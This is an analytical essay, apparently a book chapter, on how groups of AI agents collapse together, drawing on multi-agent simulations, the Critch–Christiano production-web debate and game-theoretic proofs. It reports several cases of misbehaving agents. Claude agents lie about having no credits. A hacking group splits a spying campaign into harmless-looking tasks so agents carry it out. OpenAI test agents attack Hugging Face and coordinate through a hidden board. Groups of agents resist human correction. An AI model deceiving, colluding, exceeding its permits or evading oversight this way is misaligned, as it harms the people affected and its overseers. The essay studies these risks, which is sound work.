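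A team can get stuck for good if its work creates repairs faster than it completes them. Suppose every job leads to an average of r repair jobs, because it breaks something that another agent relied on. Repairs can lead to further repairs, so each new piece of work requires this many jobs in all:

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

That is two jobs if r is 0.5 and ten if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the repairs never end.

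Larger teams are likely to have a higher r. If each colleague adds 0.02 to it, and every agent completes one job per round, a team of n agents finishes n × (1 − 0.02 × (n − 1)) pieces of new work per round:

| Agents | Repairs per job (r) | New work finished per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | 8.2 |
| 25 | 0.48 | 13.0 |
| 40 | 0.78 | 8.8 |
| 51 | 1.00 | 0 |

In this invented example, agents that would each work well alone bring one another to a halt. With 80 agents, r is 1.58 and the backlog keeps growing. If 60 of them agree to stop, the other 20 can clear it, and the team hasn't collapsed. If every agent carries on because its own next job looks worthwhile, the team stays stuck until someone outside it removes some of the agents. The older models' low merge rates in groups of 80 are consistent with this kind of collapse, but Anthropic's runs ended after 12 hours and didn't test whether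 the groups could recover.

Some mistakes are permanent even without a growing backlog. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* gives the example of an agent that deletes a database backup before it has finished moving the data. When the move fails, the data can't be restored. A lone agent can make this mistake too, but in a team the agent that deletes the backup may not know that another agent still needs it.

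*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* also describes an incident in which agents with access to email kept storing large attachments and memory files until the mail server stopped working. Each save was valid on its own, but the agents kept no record of the total amount stored. If their job was to handle email, they could no longer do it. To count this as interaction collapse, researchers would need to know whether one agent alone would have filled the server anyway, and whether the agents could have freed the space themselves.

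## Agent populations that govern themselves

The backlogged team of 80 agents described earlier could recover by itself if most of them agreed to stop working. Agents that can make binding rules could settle such matters themselves, by capping what each one takes, sharing savings or removing members. Two experiments from 2026 gave agents these powers in worlds where they could also die.

### Five worlds, four models

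In *Emergence World*, ten agents live in a simulated town for 15 days. Each agent constantly loses energy and dies if it runs out. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on which agents deserve a grant. Agents can also give credits away or steal them. At the town hall, a proposal becomes binding if it wins 70% support. Proposals can change the constitution, create a new agent or delete an existing one.

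The researchers ran five worlds with the same roles, rules and starting resources. In four of them, all ten agents ran on a single model, a different one in each world. The agents in the fifth used a mix of those four models. The crime counts below, which cover assault, theft and arson, come from the company's own article on *Emergence World*.

| World | Alive after 15 days | Crimes | Course of the run |
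|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | crime still rising on the last day |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | everyone dead in about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | no votes on proposals, everyone dead within seven days |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | many votes, little agreement, seven deaths |

The two worlds where every agent survived were very different. The Claude agents passed a dozen measures on the first day, including a tax on inactive agents, and added 32 articles to the constitution. They were less honest than the crime count suggests. In 18 confirmed cases, a Claude agent begged for a credit by saying it had none left when the ledger showed that it still had some. The Gemini agents stole, fought and burned buildings to the end.

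Violence alone therefore can't explain the deaths in the Grok world. The trouble there began within hours, when one agent punched another and the victim hit back, and by the end of the first day five agents had committed offences. But 183 crimes in four days is about 46 a day, the same rate as in the Gemini world. Stolen credits might explain the difference, since an agent without credits can't recharge. Checking this would require breaking the deaths down by cause, which the researchers haven't done.

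The agents in the mixed world tried to recover through a formal process. After most of the population had died, the town hall marked a proposal for a new agent called Lux as implemented. The survivors drew up a welcome protocol and published a letter to the newcomer, but Lux never appeared. With three voters left, any one of them could have blocked later proposals, because two votes out of three is 67%, below the 70% threshold.

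### Whether the agents brought one another down

Three of the five worlds lost more than half of their agents, which meets the researchers' definition of collapse, but they describe only Grok's world as collapsed. They call the mixed world complex and the GPT-5-mini world dysfunctional, even though their definition of dysfunctional applies only to populations that are still intact.

The GPT-5-mini agents might have died regardless of which other agents they lived with. According to the company's article, they "failed to take actions related to survival", and an agent that never recharges will die.

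However, their neighbours may have contributed. Credits come from other agents' votes, so if nobody votes for grants, every agent eventually runs out, even one that does its best to survive. The credit ledger could show which agents died through their own inaction, because they would have had unspent credits. If an agent had asked for grants and received none, the other agents' failure to vote for them may have caused its death.

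The study has no solo baseline, and a simple one would be unfair because an agent alone in the town would have nobody to vote for it. A better test would be to change the other agents, for example by putting one GPT-5-mini agent among nine Claude agents to see whether it survived.

The mixed world comes close to such a test for another model. Its three survivors included both of its Claude agents, so only one of the other eight survived. Three of those eight ran on Gemini 3 Flash, so at least two Gemini agents were lost, although all ten survived in a world of their own. Interaction collapse would produce this pattern, but two deaths in one run are weak evidence, and whether they count as collapse also depends on their cause. The company describes one agent, Mira, casting the deciding vote for its own removal. Mira could have voted to stay, so its removal is closer to deliberate stopping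 than to collapse.

The researchers ran each world several times and say that the overall pattern held, but they give figures for only one representative run of each. A single extinction is compatible with a true survival rate of up to 95%, by the bound used earlier. Readers would learn far more about the models from the number of repeats and the number of agents that survived in each than from the five published results.

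### Can the first week predict the ending?

The researchers say that the worlds had visibly diverged within a week, and that predicting the final outcome from early data therefore looks feasible. The divergence is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because two of the five populations had died by then and their outcomes no longer needed predicting.

In the other three worlds, the most obvious warning sign, the number of violations, was higher where fewer agents died. By the end of the seventh day, an automated classifier had flagged 249 violations in the Gemini world, which lost no agents, and 127 in the mixed world, which lost seven. It flagged only 23 in the GPT-5-mini world while that world's population was dying out. Tracking energy and credits would probably have given better warning, since those determine whether an agent can stay alive.

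Crime in the mixed world later levelled off. The researchers suggest that the behaviour may have reached saturation or that the agents had begun to restrain themselves. A simpler explanation, from the company's article, is that seven of the ten agents died at about that time.

The article is also more pessimistic about monitoring than the paper. It describes agent societies as hitting sudden tipping points, which could make monitoring and intervening too slow. No one has properly tested either claim, which would require choosing a warning rule from one set of runs and checking its predictions on another.

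### Laws written as code

Rehm gives agents more precise powers in a simpler world, and runs enough games to compare groups that can make laws with groups that can't. The world is the version of the GovSim fishery in which each of five agents needs seven units a round and starves if it can't cover a shortfall from savings.

After each harvest the agents talk, and any of them may propose a law as a short Python program. A law can cap catches, fine offenders, move savings between agents and a common treasury, or remove a member. The software first tests the law on a copy of the world. If the law breaks the rules of the game, for example by creating resources from nothing, the agent that proposed it gets up to two chances to fix it. The others then see a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects, and a majority decides. A law that passes runs automatically in every later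 round, so the agents don't have to trust each other to obey it.

The experiment has three regimes. In the first, the lake always holds up to 100 units. In the other two, its capacity shrinks over the first few rounds, to 65 in one and 56 in the other. Each figure below comes from 40 runs, five with each of eight models. A group survives if it lasts 12 rounds without anyone starving.

| Final capacity | Sustainable harvest | Needed by five agents | Survival without laws | Survival with laws |
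|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 56 | 28 | 35 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

In the middle regime, all five can live, but only if they save some of the early surplus. In the last regime, harvesting alone can't feed them.

Laws seem to help when resources are plentiful. Each run with laws was paired with a run without them that used the same model and random seed. In 12 pairs only the group with laws survived, and in three only the group without them did. If laws made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur 3.5% of the time (p = .035). But this was the strongest result of six such comparisons, and correcting for that multiplies the p-value by six, to .211, so the benefit is plausible but not established. The effect also varied a lot between models. With laws, Claude Haiku 4.5 survived in four of five runs instead of none, while Mistral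 Small 4 survived in one instead of three.

### The price of removing members too late

When the lake can't feed everyone, the group can shrink. The fishery's arithmetic shows how many agents must leave and why waiting is expensive. If n agents each take 7 units from a stock s, what they leave doubles, so the stock holds steady only if:

2 × (s − 7n) ≥ s, which means s ≥ 14n

| Agents | Stock they need to continue indefinitely |
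|---|---|
| 5 | 70 |
| 4 | 56 |
| 3 | 42 |
| 2 | 28 |
| 1 | 14 |

A full lake of 56 can support four agents, so removing one is enough. If the group waits until the stock has fallen to 42, it has to remove two, and at 14 it has to remove four. Savings and a nearby end date lower these numbers a little, but each round of delay tends to increase the number of agents the group has to remove.

The agents often proposed removing a member but rarely approved it. Across all three regimes, they made 2,171 valid proposals. Catch limits were the most common kind, and 35% of them passed. Setting aside schemes to share resources, the next most common were laws that would immediately remove a named member. These made up 17% of all proposals, but only 1.6% of them passed.

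In the harshest regime, 91 of the 118 such bills would have removed two or more agents at once, often including the bill's author. Agents voted for a bill 6% of the time when it would remove them and only 18% of the time when it would spare them, so self-preservation can't fully explain the low support.

Only one of the 91 proposals passed. Its text describes a fair lottery, but its code contains no random draw and ranks agents by how long they have been in the game. In round five it removed four of the five agents, including its author, and three of those four had voted for it. This was the only one of the 40 runs to reach the end without starvation. The 2.5% survival rate in the table therefore comes from one group that had shrunk to a single agent.

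Timing mattered in other runs as well. All seven groups whose first removal came in the first three rounds finished without starvation, compared with one of the six whose first removal came in the seventh round or later. This fits the arithmetic but doesn't prove that early removal prevented starvation, because groups that acted early may have been in better shape to begin with.

### What the voters saw

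To find out why removal laws fail, Rehm took a law from one of the runs and asked agents to vote on altered versions of it. The law limits catches when the stock is low and then removes any agent that still can't meet its needs. When the removal happened immediately and the ballot named the victim, agents approved the law 8% of the time. When the removal waited until the stock fell to 10, so that the list of immediate effects was empty, they approved it 55% of the time.

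Those two versions differ both in timing and in whether the ballot names anyone. A follow-up experiment separated the two:

| | Victim not named | Victim named |
|---|---|---|
| **Removal now** | 15.0% | 9.3% |
| **Removal later** | 55.0% | 33.0% |

Delay made the bigger difference. When a removal was delayed, naming the victim lowered approval by 39 percentage points if the victim was the voter and by about 5 if the victim was somebody else.

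The voters knew what the law would do. When the removal was delayed, two-thirds mentioned it in their explanations. Showing them the program's full source code made them less willing to pass either version, but they still approved the delayed one about eight times as often as the other. Some of this preference may be sensible, since a removal that depends on a future crisis might never happen.

But the delay that made this version acceptable to voters would also have made it too late to help. A lone agent needs a stock of 14 to carry on indefinitely, and this law takes effect only when the stock has fallen to 10. If the agent then takes its 7 units, the remaining 3 double to 6, and the agent starves in the next round unless it has savings.

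In a separate set of 5,760 ballots, Rehm held a simpler removal law fixed and changed only a note at the top of the instructions. When the lake could feed just four, agents approved their own removal 34% of the time without a note. This rose to 91% with a note praising sacrifice for the community and fell to 2.5% with one telling them to put their own survival first. (The first note also endorsed removal outright and promised that sacrifice would be rewarded, so it shows how far wording can push a vote, and not how far an appeal to duty would do so alone.)

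A procedural rule reduced support for removing another agent more than information about harm did. A note allowing removal only after a documented offence and a warning cut support by 28 points, while a note saying the removed agent would die cut it by 10. Rules that protect members from arbitrary expulsion could therefore prevent a group from shrinking when there is too little food and nobody has done anything wrong.

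### Reasoning, a single ruler and a reserve

Rehm tried three changes in the harshest regime, running each 40 times. One gave the agents extended reasoning before they acted. Another let a single agent enact laws without a vote. The third started the treasury with 100 units, which the agents could share out only by passing a law.

| | Survival without starvation | Removal bills enacted | Average number of agents left at the end |
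|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2.5% | 5 of 147 | 0.45 |
| Extended reasoning | 27.5% | 47 of 156 | 0.82 |
| Single ruler | 15.0% | 32 of 32 | 0.47 |
| Reserve of 100 units | 27.5% | 5 of 49 | 1.40 |

Extended reasoning helped by getting removal laws passed, but it didn't help every model. With Qwen 3.5 Flash, it shortened the average run from 10.4 rounds to 2.8.

Under a single ruler, every removal bill took effect, yet most groups still starved, so the vote wasn't the only obstacle. Four of the six successes came from Qwen 3.5 122B and the other two from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Rulers made fewer laws than majorities did, 3.3 a run compared with 3.7, which may partly explain the failures. Giving a ruler extended reasoning would help show whether concentrated power or a shortage of laws caused them.

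The shrunken lake leaves five agents 7 units short each round. A reserve of 100 covers that gap for 14 rounds, longer than the 12-round run, so the collapse was avoidable. In a much longer run, the agents would face the same choice once the reserve ran out. The money also had to reach the agents, and GPT-5.4 Nano never proposed a law to distribute it. Only three of the eight models ever survived with the reserve.

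Which remedy looks better depends on the viability limits. If expulsion counts as a loss, expelling agents limits how many are lost but doesn't prevent collapse. An operator that needed all five agents working would prefer the reserve, because every group that succeeded through extended reasoning had expelled members.

### Agreements that nobody enforces

Rehm's laws take effect automatically, but most agents that share a machine or a service have no such laws and can only make promises. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) studied how effective such promises are.

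Five coding agents each had to rebuild a different program from its finished version and its documentation, normally within 25 minutes. They shared one computer, which they needed to run and test anything. To get time on it, they bid from a budget of 1,000 credits, exchanged private messages and voted on the order of the queue. Time spent waiting in the queue counted toward an agent's deadline. When a task ended, all five moved on to another, for up to four tasks.

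Agents from four of the eight models formed alliances, such as an agreement between two agents to take turns at the front for the rest of a task. These alliances depended on memory. With GLM-5.3, they formed in 27% of negotiating rounds when the agents remembered earlier rounds, and in none when they didn't. An agent has little reason to accept a promise of a returned favour if it won't remember the promise. Some agents also used alliances to exclude others, giving a partner the slot when a rival had an equally good claim.

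The alliances tended not to last. As the runs went on, agents relied on them less and outbid one another more. Between the first and last quarters of a run, the median winning bid rose from 350 to 625 credits with GLM-5.3 and from 300 to 875 with Kimi K3.

The median winning bid also rose with GPT-5.6 Luna, from 750 to 1,000, though its agents had formed no alliances, so the failure of alliances may not explain the bidding wars. The set-up may also have undermined the alliances. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the report agents wrote after each task encouraged them to drop any strategy that hadn't finished the task. No agent of any model finished the first task, so even a good agreement would have looked like a failure.

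A bidding war isn't a collapse, because a higher bid moves an agent forward in the queue without changing the total machine time available, and the agents could still compete for the next task. Kumar and colleagues haven't established whether the alliances helped or harmed the group, which would require a comparison with a central scheduler. A test for collapse would need a limit, such as a minimum amount of machine time per task, and programs that an agent could finish if it had the computer to itself.

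### An economy that stalls and carries on

A society can also work badly for months without anyone dropping out. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, put 100 agents in a simulation of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal, for up to 26 simulated weeks. The agents worked shifts and bought food, and those who owned businesses could set prices and pay wages. They had no laws or votes.

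The experiment compared runs with few tourists to runs with 12 times as many. Business revenue was 4.62 times as high in the busy runs, because about 50% more businesses were trading and each took in roughly three times as much (1.50 × 3.07). Wages were only 3% higher, a difference that could easily be chance, and owners changed about 0.3% of the prices on their menus. Wages took up 90% of revenue in the quiet runs and 20% in the busy ones.

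Money given directly to agents hardly moved either. In another set of runs, 20 randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each, and almost two weeks later they still held 97% of it.

This is at most an ordinary coordination failure. The agents went on working and buying, and any owner could have raised wages the following week. It counts as one only if higher wages would have left the group better off, which the experiment didn't test. The owners gained from the extra tourists, and the workers were no worse off than before.

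The set-up also made change unlikely. In a typical run, agents used the price-setting tool about 18 times out of some 28,000 actions. Regmi and colleagues can't tell how much of the lack of change comes from the agents and how much from the fixed menus they started with. The agents also couldn't easily have discussed changes. Between 94% and 97% of their invitations to talk failed, mostly because the platform limited how many conversations could run at once, and the agents kept sending invitations despite thousands of identical error messages.

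The longer runs show that the economy could still change, though slowly. After two weeks, agents' wealth rankings were almost the same as at the start, with a correlation of 0.96. The correlation was 0.83 after 12 weeks, and 0.75 in the one run that lasted 26 weeks. Two-week runs alone might have suggested that the economy could no longer change.

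## Would aligning each agent prevent collapse?

Many of the agents described so far roughly followed their instructions, and their groups still failed. Researchers disagree about whether better alignment would have prevented these failures. An agent is aligned with its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, if it tries to do what that principal wants.

### The production web

In a 2021 essay, the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that competition can destroy what people need to live even if no AI system intends it. His main example is a story about automated companies. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, tell a later version of it:

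1. Software firms sell assistants that recommend business decisions. Managers find that the assistants can do nearly all of their work, and similar software takes over engineering.
2. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. Living standards rise in almost every country, and most people who lose their jobs get generous severance pay.
3. Companies that keep human workers can't match their rivals' prices. Almost all companies either automate fully or close.
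4. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing increasingly trade with one another, because those deals are quicker. Together they form a "production web" that can run without any input from people.
5. Auditors can't follow what the companies are doing, and even the boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time people are sure that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't stop them.
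6. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

At best, people manage to shut the web down and then face decades of economic disruption, possibly with famine. At worst, they die out.

The argument behind the story has four premises:

- a company that hands more decisions to AI gains an advantage;
- companies that refuse the advantage lose their place to companies that take it;
- people fail to agree on when to slow down or stop;
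- once automated companies can supply one another, they no longer profit from protecting people.

Because of the second premise, replacing individual agents wouldn't help. A careful company that takes over from a careless one soon faces the same choice between automating and closing. Critch calls such a process "agent-agnostic". He tells one story in which companies automate management first and another in which they automate engineering first, and both end the same way. The stories illustrate the claim but aren't evidence for it, since he chose the endings.

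In this story, people are the agents that become non-viable. Critch recalls giving a talk at Berkeley with a diagram of Earth drifting out of the region of states where humans could exist, which is a viability region for a whole species. People lived without the production web before it existed, so they were viable among other agents. It is interaction collapse if they die out because of the web, but not if they shut it down and recover, however painfully. The collapse was avoidable if some agreement could have prevented it. The comparison with life without the web has to start before automation, because by the end people may no longer be able to live without the companies.

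### The reply, and Critch's answer

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that the story needs a failure of alignment as well as competition. He and others in the discussion reasoned roughly as follows:

- an aligned company uses its resources for its shareholders, who need food, water and air;
- an aligned system that foresees the loss of these things warns the people it serves;
- people who expect to die otherwise have a strong reason to bargain, and a few governments have enough power to enforce a deal.

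If the disaster happens anyway, at least one of these premises must be false, and Christiano thinks it would be one of the first two. He asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't discuss the problem openly with the board.

Critch answered that the board will have told the automated executive not to. At first, the executive meets the board regularly to check that its decisions are what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer. The executive warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but it obeys. Every board would prefer that all companies kept the meetings, but the boards never reach an agreement.

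Christiano doesn't accept that this executive is aligned. He considers it a central example of misalignment when a system keeps its board happy with each decision while drifting further from what the board really wants. The dispute is therefore partly about what "alignment" means. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and thinks each board could knowingly accept a little less of it to keep up with the others.

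Critch and Christiano disagree less about the story itself. Both see it as a failure to bargain, and Critch agreed that it would no longer be very plausible if either alignment or coordination were much better. But he thinks additional researchers would do more good by working on coordination, while Christiano thinks it is easier to make progress on alignment.

### Bargaining, commitment and speed

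Whether aligned agents would escape the production web depends partly on how many parties have to agree. Suppose that each company gains 1 by dropping the meetings, but if every company drops them, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which each board loses 100. Each board then gains 1 and expects to lose 50. With five companies contributing equally to the risk, a board that drops its own meetings adds 10 percentage points to the risk and expects to lose 10 as a result, so it keeps them even without an agreement. With 100 companies, it adds only half a point and expects to lose 0.5, so every board drops the meetings. Aligned agents are therefore more likely to escape if a few governments can decide for all the companies.

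The cost of protecting people matters too. Christiano thinks it is tiny. He compared an owner who reinvests 95% of their income with others who reinvest 99%, and estimated that the first owner's share of wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the share of income reinvested, the fall is only 31%, but it would be 83% if protecting people left just 80% to reinvest. These figures assume, however, that a company with higher costs only grows more slowly. In the production web, its customers leave for cheaper rivals, so even a small extra cost could force it to close.

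An agreement also has to be binding, because each company would gain by secretly breaking it. Rehm's fishers could pass laws that ran automatically, but the coding agents that shared a computer could only make promises, and they relied on those promises less over time.

Binding commitments can themselves be dangerous. One participant in the discussion imagined military AI systems that sincerely advise their governments to commit to automatic retaliation. Something triggers the retaliation, and the war moves too fast for anyone to stop it. Each system is trying to serve its government but is bad at bargaining. Another participant replied that systems trusted with such decisions should be able to forecast the risk. That depends on their competence, which an agent can lack even if its aims are right.

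Speed matters because people may have to act before they see any harm. In the earlier stock example, an agent that starts with 11 units meets its need three times and dies at the fourth harvest. A production web could pass a similar point of no return while living standards were still rising. Aligned advisers would help only if they foresaw that point early enough for their principals to finish negotiating before the web reached it.

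### Insufficient by logic

The claim that agents can all be perfectly aligned and still collapse together is purely logical, so a single example is enough to prove it.

In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) study games in which each principal hands all decisions to one agent. They prove that even if every agent shares its principal's preferences exactly and responds perfectly to the others, the only equilibrium can lose almost all the welfare at stake. Suppose each of two agents earns its principal 100 if both hold back and 1 if both grab. If only one grabs, it earns 101 and the other earns 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma: each agent earns 1 more by grabbing, whatever the other does, so both grab. If each principal needs 50 to stay in business, both go out of business even though each agent acted on its principal's preferences.

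Sourbut and colleagues also prove that the same can happen when the agents want nearly the same thing. For example, in a standard game called the traveller's dilemma, two agents each name a whole number from 2 to 100, and both receive the lower number. If the numbers differ, the agent that named the lower one gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. Their payoffs never differ by more than 4, but each gains by naming a number one below the other's, and the only equilibrium is for both to name 2.

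Aligned, individually skilled agents that also cooperated perfectly would be guaranteed to reach an efficient result, meaning that no principal could do better without another doing worse. This is partly true by definition, because Sourbut and colleagues measure cooperation by how much of the available welfare the agents obtain. But efficiency doesn't guarantee that every agent survives. If a stock can support only one of two agents, giving it all to one can be efficient even though the other starves.

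A second proof, about agents' abilities, appears in *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026). It shows that two agents can reach a forbidden result together even when neither can reach it alone. For example, one agent can read confidential files but can't send them out, and the other can send email but can't read the files. Checking each agent separately would miss the possible leak, so the check has to cover their combined abilities. Spera notes that the mathematics is not new. Of 900 public records of AI systems using several tools, 42.6% contained a step that required more than one ability at once. That figure doesn't measure how often such combinations do harm.

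No experiment could overturn these proofs. Someone who still thinks aligning each agent is enough has to define alignment more broadly or argue that the counterexamples are rare in practice.

### Insufficient in practice

Training methods are one reason such failures might be common. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that developers mostly train and test AI on fixed texts, reward models and benchmarks, which don't adapt to the AI. In the usual mathematical model of training, the chance of moving from one state to another depends only on the current state and the agent's action. After deployment, people, institutions and other AI systems respond to the agent's whole strategy, so those chances change.

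For example, suppose a developer trains one agent on the ten-agent radio channel while the other nine each transmit in 10% of the slots. The agent's best strategy is to transmit in every slot, which gets a message through in 38.7% of them. If the developer then gives all ten users a copy of this agent, no messages get through. The agent's goal was right, but it learned nothing in training about what happens when the others also transmit in every slot.

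Trivedi and colleagues also argue that better prediction won't solve the problem. There are no past data on a world that contains the new system, others may change their behaviour in response to the predictions, and there are too many possible combinations to model. They add that even a perfect forecaster would lack the legitimacy to decide for everyone else. These are good reasons to doubt that an agent could foresee everything, but an agent on the channel only needs to foresee that its copies will act as it does. The paper contains no experiment. The obvious one would be to train some agents with partners that adapt and others with partners that don't, then compare how long their groups last.

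De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, did test groups. In a typical run, 50 copies of one model each supported one of two opinions. At each step, one agent saw what all the others supported and chose again. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula fitted nearly all the choices:

chance of choosing opinion A = ½ × (1 + tanh(β × (m + h)))

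Here m is the share of agents that support A minus the share that support B, β is how strongly the majority influences each agent, h is the model's own leaning towards A, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1.

With β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent in an evenly split group chooses A 60% of the time. But if nearly everyone starts out supporting B, the group settles with about 96% still supporting B, even though the agents' preference for A hasn't changed. With the same β, h would have to be above about 0.27 for the group to leave B. More than 60% of the opinion pairs for one model, Gemma 3 27B, were in the range where groups can get stuck.

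A temporary push can also change a group's opinion even after the push ends. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that never changed their minds to a group of 50, and the original 50 kept the new opinion after the 35 were removed. The paper calls the number of agents needed for such a push small, but 35 is large compared with 50. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, Gemma's groups returned to renewables from every starting point, so a strong enough leaning does protect a group.

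In this experiment, "misaligned" means only that a group holds the opposite opinion to the one it would reach from an even split, even on contested political questions. The agents had no memory and no task beyond choosing. A trapped group's function would have collapsed only if its job were to give the other answer.

Real incidents also provide some evidence. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson (2026) argues that safety properties of individual agents often fail to carry over to groups. In one case, a hacking group used Claude to split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which other Claude agents then carried out. An agent that refuses harmful requests may accept every one of those tasks. Anderson also cites research showing that a group of agents can fail to accept human correction even when each agent in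 it would.

In another incident, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test attacked the company Hugging Face. They shared methods on a hidden message board, and one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so. But Anderson thinks the agents probably found the board because they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring and weakened the models' refusals. The incident is therefore weak evidence about aligned agents. Neither case was interaction collapse, since the agents could still carry on.

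Training agents together may not be a simple remedy. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that agents came to defer to one another partly because they were trained to work under an orchestrator, an agent that assigns tasks to others.

A direct test would take agents that serve their principals well when working alone and put them in a setting where a planner could keep everyone viable. Researchers could then vary the number of principals, the agents' power to make binding agreements and the time they have to negotiate. The results would support Christiano if collapse disappeared once the agents could forecast it and make binding agreements, and Critch if it persisted when researchers swapped in different aligned models. Existing results suggest that the choice of agents matters a lot, at least on a small scale. Anthropic's migration conflicts ended very differently with different models,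 and in *Emergence World* some Gemini agents didn't survive in a mixed town, although all ten survived in a town of only Gemini agents.

### Alignment that includes joint effects

Aligning each agent might prevent collapse if alignment required more than serving the agent's own principal. Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* that alignment depends on an agent's social setting and changes as agents interact. They call alignment "holistic" when an agent's objectives fit with those of other agents without compromising the balance of users' preferences and values, while ensuring humanity's well-being.

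In their example, agents acting for four parties have to deliver medical aid together after an earthquake. A charity wants aid to go where the need is greatest, two governments each favour their own citizens, and a delivery company wants to keep costs down. Even if each agent served its own party faithfully, some victims could still be left without help.

If an aligned agent is one that ensures humanity's well-being, then aligned agents can't cause a human catastrophe, by definition. But a single agent can't guarantee that everyone will be well. In the GovSim fishery, for example, four agents can empty the lake whatever the fifth does. A weaker standard requires only that an agent give some weight to what happens to others.

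Giving even a little weight to the other agent's payoff can remove a dilemma. In the game where grabbing earns 101, both agents hold back if each gives the other's earnings just over 1% of the weight it gives its own. In the traveller's dilemma, that weight must be more than a third before both naming 100 becomes an equilibrium. Both naming 2 remains an equilibrium, so the agents still have to settle on the better outcome.

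Agents that care about others can still lack facts or reason badly. The agents in the hidden-profile tests all wanted the right answer, but groups often missed it because members didn't share what only they knew. Many GovSim groups lasted longer when they were given one extra sentence about how much they could safely take, although their goals hadn't changed.

To test this broader kind of alignment, researchers could reward every agent for the group's result and see which collapses still happen. The collapses that stopped would have come from conflicting interests, and the rest from poor reasoning, communication or information. The test should also include groups in which one agent serves only its own principal, because a developer can't choose how other developers train their agents.
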